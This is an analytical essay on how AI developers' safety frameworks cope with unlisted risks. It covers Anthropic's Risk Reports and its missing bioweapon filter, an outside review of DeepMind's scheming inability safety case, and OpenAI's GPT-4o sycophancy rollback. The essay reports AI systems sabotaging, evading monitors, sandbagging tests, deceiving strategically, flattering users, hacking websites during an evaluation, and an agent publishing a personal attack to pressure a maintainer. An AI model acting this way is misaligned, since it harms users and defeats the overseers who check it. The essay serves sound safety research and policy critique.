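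Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer commits the company to making a compelling case about threat models it has not evaluated. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain how it chose the threat models, assess the remaining risk from each, and give an overall assessment. It does not have to argue that the risks it left out are small.

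In its *Risk Report* (2026) from February, Anthropic says it focuses on a "small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The four risks are sabotage by AI models, automated research, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic believes that concentrating on a few threats produces stronger safeguards, some of which will also help against other threats. That wider benefit is plausible for the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, which may detect many kinds of misbehaviour, but less so for a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, since it will not stop a cyberattack.

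Anthropic prioritizes threats that are both highly damaging and highly likely, and that AI clearly makes more dangerous. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. This exception is necessary, but it only helps when someone has already thought of such a reason.

A list of threats can also be incomplete because a listed threat may have unlisted causes. For sabotage, the February report describes eight pathways, such as a model planting a hidden weakness in software or corrupting its successors' training data. Anthropic says that many others exist and that nobody understands them deeply. It declines to argue that its list is sufficient, but claims that the eight pathways, together with others with similar risk factors and safeguards, "collectively cover the vast majority of relevant risk".

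How reassuring this is depends on whether "relevant risk" means the risk before or after safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vast majority is 90% and that the total risk before safeguards is 100 units. If safeguards remove 95% of the 90 covered units, 4.5 remain. The other 10 units come from pathways that those safeguards may not address. If they don't, the total is 14.5 units, and more than two-thirds of it comes from pathways outside the claim. If Anthropic instead means 90% of the risk after safeguards, those pathways add only half a unit to the 4.5. The distinction matters more as safeguards against the listed pathways improve.

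On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that the Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the February ratings are verbal. For example, Anthropic rates the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible" and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Overall, it judges that risk is low for each priority threat model and that its work therefore passes a cost-benefit test for society. Like carmakers under ISO 26262, Anthropic rates each risk separately and does not add the risks up.

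The February report does have one strong feature, a table of the claims on which the sabotage argument depends, with examples of what would cast doubt on each. One claim is that many forms of monitoring let people see the model's behaviour. Anthropic would reconsider it if a new model worked in a setting where one of the pathways applied and fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what it did. Another example is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. These examples are defeaters, and the ones with thresholds work much like the safety performance indicators in the car standard UL 4600.

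### Eleven months without a filter

The August 2026 Risk Report revealed a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that the February report had missed. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models there, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had stopped the classifiers from blocking or logging suspicious conversations.

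Anthropic then had a Claude model check every human message from the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger. This conclusion depends partly on how well the model recognised dangerous conversations, since people read few of the transcripts.

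Anthropic had listed biological weapons as a threat and classifiers as the safeguard. Nobody had considered that the classifiers might be missing from the platforms. Like the reflective strips, this was an unlisted cause of a listed danger. The February table of defeaters could not have helped, because it covered only the argument about sabotage.

Anthropic drew the right lesson about $u$. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and it changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. We can infer little from one surprise about how many remain, but it is evidence that the earlier search was weaker than Anthropic had believed.

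Anthropic learned of a second incident on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models they were not supposed to use, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this access had been possible for several weeks.

The August report also raised the risk rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from very low to low. Anthropic gave recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations as the reason, although cyber risk is not one of its priority threats. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes one set of these, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by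 events at OpenAI. The late discovery weakens any argument that the company would have noticed severe misbehaviour.

Testing is also getting harder. Anthropic said it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

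Anthropic made a stronger claim about its eight pathways in August than it had in February. One of its numbered claims is now that "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz disagrees. He finds the list useful but argues that a company's success against eight dangers it has prepared for is weak evidence about a ninth. The eight would be better evidence if they were a held-out test, with dangers that nobody had in mind when designing the safeguards. AMLAS has a similar rule for test data.

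Anthropic's monitors look for specific problems such as deception, weakened security and anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Mowshowitz also suggests adding a category for behaviour that the monitor cannot explain, and leaving no activity completely unchecked. Anthropic already samples a tiny share of all internal traffic, though not consistently. Like investigating every unexplained wheel slip, these changes could catch a danger that nobody has named, but they would also produce more false alarms.

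### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger must meet several conditions to be tracked, one of which is that OpenAI can measure the relevant capability. A severe danger that nobody knows how to test for therefore cannot qualify, so the strictest rules don't cover some of the least understood dangers. OpenAI puts some of these, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining its safeguards, into separate research categories. This is more informative than leaving them out, but the research categories have no thresholds that trigger safeguards.

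In the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep looking for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk as they emerge". Collman and colleagues, who reviewed that version, welcomed the acknowledgement of unknown risks but objected that a company needs protection against such risks before identifying them.

Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In the February 2025 version, it derived these levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to such harm. In September 2025, it added a level for harmful manipulation and described a broader assessment that includes a systematic search for risks and an explicit decision on whether they are acceptable. The company requires a safety case when a model reaches certain levels, and it has published one to argue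 that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

The lists compare as follows:

| Danger | EU Code | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Research only | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
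| AI that speeds up AI research | Not separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that act against their operators | Yes | Yes | Research only | Exploratory |

Comparing companies' lists is an easy way to find gaps, since a danger that one company leaves out may be on another's list. But the overlap between lists can't be used for a capture-recapture estimate of how many dangers are missing from all of them, because the lists are not independent. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

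Companies can also remove part of a danger from the list by redefining it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons originally covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make them. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The revision is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 and not only far worse ones. But The Next Web reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may give capable groups significant help without meeting the new threshold. Haugen and Rausand advise setting the criterion before the analysis to prevent changes like this from being made in response to the results.

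### State laws: fast reports and, later, audits

Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both state laws require companies to publish a safety framework. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

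California's definition of such an incident is itself a list, which includes injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or by evading its developer's control. A terrible accident of another kind might not qualify. Anthropic's missing filter probably wouldn't have qualified either, because nobody found any resulting harm. UL 4600 requires developers to learn from breaches of an indicator as well as from accidents. If a company reports only disasters, regulators have little chance to learn from near misses.

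Illinois's law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could notice a threat missing from a company's framework, but only if the audit covers more than whether the company followed that framework. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but under its policy the review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes".

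### Should companies put a figure on the rest?

Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' frameworks as of early 2025. They conclude that the companies identify individual dangers but don't estimate the total risk. None of the companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or described a process for assigning probabilities to risks, known or unknown. Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate, among other things, the chances that it fails to anticipate a dangerous capability and that it fails to detect one. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines that the detector finds is not enough.

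They also give a reason to expect $u$ to grow as models improve. The abilities of a general-purpose model tend to rise together, so a model that crosses one listed threshold may also have crossed one that nobody has listed. Safeguards designed for the listed ability may not work against the other. (Collman and colleagues think a catastrophe on the scale of extinction is very likely if this research continues, but their argument about incomplete lists doesn't depend on that.)

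One could reply that any figure for unknown risks would be a guess. Anthropic says something similar even about a listed risk, automated research. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says the probabilities are hard to assess and its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A precise number could hide that disagreement and give the public false confidence.

Collman and colleagues answer that a company should publish its guess anyway, with wide uncertainty, and update it as it learns more. Aviation offers some support, since regulators have kept the one-in-a-billion objective for decades even though it rests on a guess about how long the hazard list is. But regulators could check that objective against the results of millions of flights. No AI company has a comparable record for catastrophes, and letting catastrophes happen in order to build one would be unacceptable.

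Even a rough figure would make changes in a risk rating easier to understand. When Anthropic moved its February rating from very low to low, readers could not tell how large the correction was. The earlier estimate could have been wrong by a factor of 100, if very low meant one in 10,000 and low meant one in 100, or by a factor of two, if they meant one in 1,000 and one in 500. Mowshowitz notes that the terms have no strict definition. He would call the risk at least low and is inclined to say medium, but without numbers it is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree.

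Supporters of version 3 argue instead that a narrow claim is more honest than a broad one the company cannot defend. Williams and Freund make this argument mainly about Anthropic's old commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the commitment but use an escape clause that applied when competitors had weaker safeguards, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it added. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third, though their first reaction to the new policy was negative and they still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own.

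The same reasoning applies to the claim about unlisted risks. Anthropic probably could not have argued convincingly that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk, and the missing filter shows how easily it could overlook a weakness even in a threat it had studied closely. Withdrawing the unsupported claim was better than repeating it. But the acceptance claim now has less support, because the public is still exposed to the risks that the narrower claim leaves out. A company that cannot say whether $u$ is small has more reason to limit what its models can do or to release them more slowly.

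Honesty also helps more if outsiders can check it. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review in two cases. One is when a model could dramatically accelerate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The other is when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Even then, one of the reviewer's main tasks is to judge whether the report contains enough information about the "identified risks".

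Reviewers can find more than that if a company lets them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research. METR writes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, given only the original report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating, though more evidence had appeared since. METR also raised the possibility that AI could contribute to the same danger by speeding up research substantially before it automates all of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such reviews since April 2026 but, according to The Next Web, did not request one of the August report.

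## An outside review of Google DeepMind's inability safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong and colleagues, so outsiders could review it without an invitation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, describes how six reviewers later spent three months looking for flaws in it. DeepMind's argument is unusual because it does not depend on a full list of the ways the model could cause harm.

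### How an inability argument avoids the list

In an inability argument, a developer claims that every route to severe harm requires a certain capability, and that tests show its model lacks that capability. If both claims are true, the model can't cause severe harm by any route, including those nobody has thought of, so the developer doesn't have to list them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what such a safety case might contain. The developer sets a limit, such as a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. It asks experts which capabilities would be dangerous enough to count as red lines, then tests whether the model stays below them. The developer includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and has to write a new safety case once the margin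 is used up. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

The weak point is the word "every". Somebody might argue that a car without an engine can't run anyone over, but it can still roll down a hill. One overlooked route of this kind is enough to make the argument fail. The total risk is

$R = p \cdot h + v$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model has the necessary capability despite the test results, $h$ is the risk it would then pose through the routes that need it, and $v$ is the risk from routes that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that $h$ is 1 in 100 and $v$ is 1 in 1,000. If $p$ is 10%, the total risk is 2 in 1,000. Tests that cut $p$ to 1% would lower the total only to 1.1 in 1,000, because they don't reduce $v$.

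A developer can be sure that $v$ is zero only if the capability is logically necessary, just as SMIRK's two hazards logically covered every wrong braking decision. Without an argument of that kind, $v$ includes every route the developer overlooked, so the incomplete list still leaves doubt about whether the capability is necessary.

### DeepMind's two necessary capabilities

DeepMind's main concern was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The safety case's top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

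DeepMind first claims that a misaligned model would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which it runs. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind then claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them, which would be enough to rule out severe harm from misalignment if both are necessary.

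Phuong and colleagues considered the threat that a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. They based the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. They argued that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, they relied on what they described as expert consensus.

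Google DeepMind tested situational awareness with eleven tasks and stealth with five. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) briefly describes two of them. In one awareness task, the model's settings limit the length of its answers, and it can finish the job only if it notices the limit and changes the settings. In one stealth task, the model works in customer support, where breaking the rules saves time but a separate system makes occasional checks.

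Barrett and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most relevant stealth tasks, and that current models did not reliably find and remove the hidden limits in the awareness tasks. The results were less reassuring in a task about influencing people, where models swayed human decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

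Google has since used the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tasks and one of the four stealth tasks, which Google considered broadly similar to the Gemini 2.5 models' results. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google relied heavily on this inability argument, but it calls the approach exploratory and has not set explicit criteria for accepting risk under it.

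### Assurance 2.0

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases. Bloomfield is one of the reviewers and also worked on the worst-case bound for software faults.

Under this method, the developer divides the top claim of a safety case into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with evidence. The developer must explain why each set of smaller claims is enough to establish the larger one, and why each piece of evidence bears on its claim. For example, a model's failure to change a settings file is relevant only if a model with situational awareness would probably have changed it.

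Reviewers then look for defeaters at every point in the argument. The developer must either answer each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, which means estimating the risk it leaves and explaining why that risk is acceptable. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

This standard is demanding when a list may be incomplete, because it is always credible that somebody has missed a route to harm. The developer can't remove that doubt, so it has to treat it as a residual doubt and estimate its risk, which means estimating $v$ in the formula above. Assurance 2.0 does not provide the estimate, but a reviewer applying it can object when the estimate is missing.

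### Missing definitions

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week, for a total of roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for an unusually explicit argument, thoughtful tests and the decision to publish both. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They also found several basic terms missing.

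DeepMind did not define "severe harm". In another paper, its researchers had written that society should set the threshold. The reviewers needed one to continue, so they chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind also provided no model of the system, meaning a description of what the safety case covers and how its parts interact. The claim might apply to the language model alone or also to its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. This matters because prompts and stored notes can tell a model about its situation even if it could not have worked that out alone. (For Gemini 3 Pro, at least, Google ran the tests with added software that helps the model plan and reflect,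 but this is still much less than a full working setup.)

The safety case also covers "internal deployment" without saying whether this means use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Far more could go wrong if the whole company had access, because Google's employees maintain services that billions of people use.

The safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not tied this period to anything measurable, such as a test score that would end it early. DeepMind was also trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers.

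### Two accidents that needed no stealth

The most important objection concerns the claim that both capabilities are necessary. DeepMind supported this claim with the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers tested that premise by looking for people who had caused severe harm despite such oversight.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks, without anyone having to hide it, and reached a system where it could do enormous damage.

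The CrowdStrike outage is enough to refute a claim about every route, even though it is the only example that meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the $1 billion threshold.

A defender of DeepMind could reply that both were accidents, while the safety case is about a model that schemes. DeepMind could then narrow its top claim to harm through scheming, as the reviewers recommend. Scheming is covert by definition, so it follows almost by logic alone that it requires some stealth, but not that it requires as much as the most skilled humans have. The narrower claim would be easier to defend because it would exclude disasters that a model caused openly or by mistake, but DeepMind would need another argument for those cases.

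The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against that assumption.

The reviewers also searched for routes to harm that need neither stealth nor situational awareness. An employee might give an AI agent far more access than its task requires, and the agent might then cause an outage by mistake. Staff might also rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to check. The reviewers worked out three scenarios that begin with an employee's error and judged them all moderately plausible. Both capabilities would make the harm easier in each scenario, but neither is necessary. All of these routes belong in $v$, so a model's failure on DeepMind's tests is not evidence of how likely they are.

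### How much the tests support

The reviewers judged each piece of evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words rather than probabilities, which they considered too subjective.

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks test nearly the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a settings file. The suite therefore contains about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with situational awareness would still fail each distinct test half the time. It would fail all of eleven independent tests only about once in 2,000 attempts, but it would fail all of three once in eight. Failing the whole suite is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks situational awareness if the suite contains only three distinct tests.

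Only two of the five stealth tasks meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks the specific behaviours tested, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the capabilities that would matter in real use.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and see a reason to fail it, so failing an awareness test is least reliable as evidence of inability for the models that the test is meant to detect. DeepMind acknowledged this problem but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument that would rule it out. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran automated checks for sandbagging and had people read transcripts. They found no sandbagging, though in some transcripts the model indicated that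 it knew its environment was artificial.

### DeepMind's part and the recommendations

The reviewers thank Mary Phuong, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, for clarifying the top claim, but their review includes no reply from the company. Google later described the approach as exploratory, which would answer some of the criticism, since the reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision. That answer is weaker because Google also used the conclusion to dismiss the risk from Gemini 3 Pro's deceptive behaviour.

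Six days before the review's date, Google updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to require periodic risk assessments for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to get around basic oversight. These assessments will cover high-risk uses inside the company. This addresses part of the concern about internal deployment, but only once a model has reached that level of capability, and most of the routes in $v$ do not depend on reaching it.

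Barrett and colleagues want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, what system and setting it covers, and what would make it invalid. They recommend giving trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence, and naming the company, rather than individual employees, as the author, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work. They also ask for evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to the model and who can stop a release, since test results can't show whether a company will maintain its oversight.

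One item on their list is a hazard log with "an argument for completeness". No developer can fully provide that argument for a general-purpose model, so a sufficiency argument would have to replace it.

The review recommends that reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe and try to show it. Each reviewer should work out possible routes to harm before seeing the developer's analysis or talking with colleagues, because people who have read a list tend to limit their thinking to what is on it.

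### How well did the review find what was missing?

DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. The reviewers added the other ten at a cost that is tiny for a company of Google's size. Their best objections came from comparing the wording of a claim with well-known accidents, which required no secret information. This suggests that DeepMind could have found the same counterexamples if it had assigned someone to look for them.

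The overlap of ten is a poor basis for a capture-recapture estimate of how many defeaters both groups missed, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list and so the two searches were not independent. The six reviewers wrote down their initial doubts separately, and the overlap between those notes would be a better basis.

Outside reviewers can refute a claim that covers every route much more easily than they can confirm one. If the six reviewers had found no counterexample, readers could have concluded only that one part-time team had failed to find any. Some findings are also hard to interpret because the reviewers lacked access. They acknowledge that DeepMind may have an unpublished hazard log and system model. If so, part of their criticism is about disclosure rather than safety.

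The larger problem is that the review came too late to inform the original decision, though it can improve the next safety case. It appeared eleven months after a safety case that was meant to last four months, and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in between. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then reported further gains in its misalignment assessment for Gemini 3.1 Pro but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

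Reviewers could save time by examining the two steps of an inability argument separately. The first step, testing what a model can do, has to be repeated for each new model. The second, the claim that severe harm requires certain capabilities, depends mainly on how a company uses and supervises its models. Outsiders could therefore start challenging that claim before the next model exists and return to it when the company gives its models new access or relaxes its oversight.

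## Whether the arguments transfer to general-purpose models

An inability argument stops working once a model has the capability it was supposed to lack. Frontier model developers then need the same four substitutes for a complete hazard list as carmakers do: a statistical bound, a rigorous process, containment and field feedback. Engineers developed all four for products whose use they could describe in advance, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

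McDermid and colleagues, three safety researchers at the University of York, show that the protection a system needs depends on how it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. When the same robot works in a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they approach. McDermid and colleagues call assessing a system for a particular use "downstream" safety. Most work on frontier models is "upstream", meaning that researchers examine what a model can do without reference to a particular use.

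### Counting failures when the use is unknown

The stopping rule works only if the test resembles the operational profile, and a chatbot's profile can change within a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year earlier. A test built from the previous year's conversations would have contained too few requests for such advice.

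Some users also look for failures on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, cites a competition that turned up over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Deliberate attacks break another condition of the Poisson model, that one failure does not make the next more likely. Anyone who finds a way round a safeguard can publish it, and thousands of people may copy it the same day. A month without failures before publication is therefore poor evidence of how many failures will occur in the month after.

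A test also needs an acceptable failure rate. Carmakers can start from the accident rate of human drivers, but nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for a model that gives medical advice in one conversation and writes software in the next. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may allow no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeed in tens of percent of attempts in some evaluations. McDermid and colleagues add that the importance of this gap depends on the context.

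Suppose, with invented figures, that a model controls the heating in an office building. Somebody tries to jailbreak it once in 10,000 hours, one attempt in five succeeds, and a mechanical cut-out fails to stop the overheating one time in 100. The rate of dangerous overheating is

$0.0001 \times 0.2 \times 0.01 = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour,

or once in five million hours. On a public website where somebody tries every hour and nothing checks the output, the same model would produce something dangerous every five hours. Its jailbreak rate is 20% in both places.

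Counting can't work for catastrophes in any context. Buhl and colleagues' limit for events that kill 1,000 or more people is one in ten million per year. To show by the stopping rule that a model meets this limit, a developer would need 30 million years without such an event. Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait, because the limit applies to all of them together.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that a developer could count how often a safeguard intervenes and set a target for that number instead. If several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone is harmed, a moderate number of interventions may be acceptable. The developer can measure this number, but it doesn't cover dangers for which nobody designed a safeguard.

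Heavy use makes counting much more informative about frequent, minor failures. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and a certain failure affects one in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of including it. The failure would happen about 100 times on the first day after release, and a review of 3 million random conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, although reviewers would still have to recognise it as a failure. Carmakers rarely get this much evidence so quickly.

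### A careful process with an uncertain effect

Developers of frontier models can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and pay people to attack it before release. To argue from rigour of process that the remaining risk is acceptable, they would also need to know how many undiscovered failures usually remain after these steps. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus to build on. Standards bodies wrote most AI risk standards for narrower systems, and some newer practices may undermine established risk management. Ziosi and colleagues also warn against taking a short list of open problems in an area as a sign of maturity, because researchers may understand the area too poorly to name its problems. For the same reason, a short hazard log may not mean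 that a model has few hazards.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that most safety cases for frontier models begin too late, because developers argue that a model is safe to release if testers found nothing seriously wrong with the finished product. Aerospace engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but their safety case also covers the design decisions made before the test. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep a hazard log and to argue from the whole life of a model, from choosing the training data to retiring the model.

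The criticism is fair, but evidence about development is weaker for AI models than in aerospace. An engineer can calculate how well a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, but an AI developer usually has to train and test a model to find out what a change to the training data does. The argument therefore still depends on testing.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this as an example and suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the tests measure only the scheming they can provoke. In the formula $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n + u$, that scheming belongs to one of the $r$ terms, which cover listed failures, while $u$, the risk from unlisted failures, remains unmeasured. The sample safety case from Feakins and colleagues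 names two hazardous events, ends the list with "etc", and includes a separate element for confidence that the list is complete and relevant. Nobody yet knows what evidence would support that confidence for a general-purpose model.

### Containment inside a product and outside it

A company that builds one product around a general-purpose model can contain failures much as aircraft engineers do. If an airline's booking assistant can refund at most 200 euros, the limit holds whether the assistant misunderstood the customer, was tricked or failed in a way nobody has thought of. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus covers AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight. Its first principle is "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task requires.

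The model's developer can't set such limits for every product in advance. ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle, or a mixture. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

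Containment is weakest when users connect a model to whatever they like. OpenClaw, a program for personal use, gives a model broad permissions and tools. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a real incident in which the maintainer of a software library rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The user decides what such an agent can reach, and the model's developer may never find out.

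A second AI model could watch the agent, but the two models may share weaknesses, as two pedestrian detectors can. Developers also lose control of a model once they publish its weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the copies can't be recalled. The Singapore Consensus puts such open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a dangerous capability to a closed model may therefore delay its spread by less than a year.

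### Field feedback: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer that runs its model as an online service can watch for problems from the first day and replace the model for all users at once. OpenAI did this when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT praised hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

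OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff had talked with the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions.

OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a hazard, but no test in its release process measured it and no condition for release covered it. The company had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

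The A/B test was misleading. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the update, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the result by the same kind of rating, so a weakness in the ratings could affect both the model and the test, which is a common cause failure. OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together.

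Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. It has since called this the wrong decision. In a safety case, the testers' remark would have been a defeater, which somebody would have had to answer.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained about the model's tone (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that day it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Waymo, by comparison, needed eight weeks from the first known school bus event to correct all its cars.

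OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good, and to give some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. The sycophancy tests guard against the known problem returning. The other changes could also catch a problem nobody has named, but they depend on managers acting on a tester's unease when the metrics look good.

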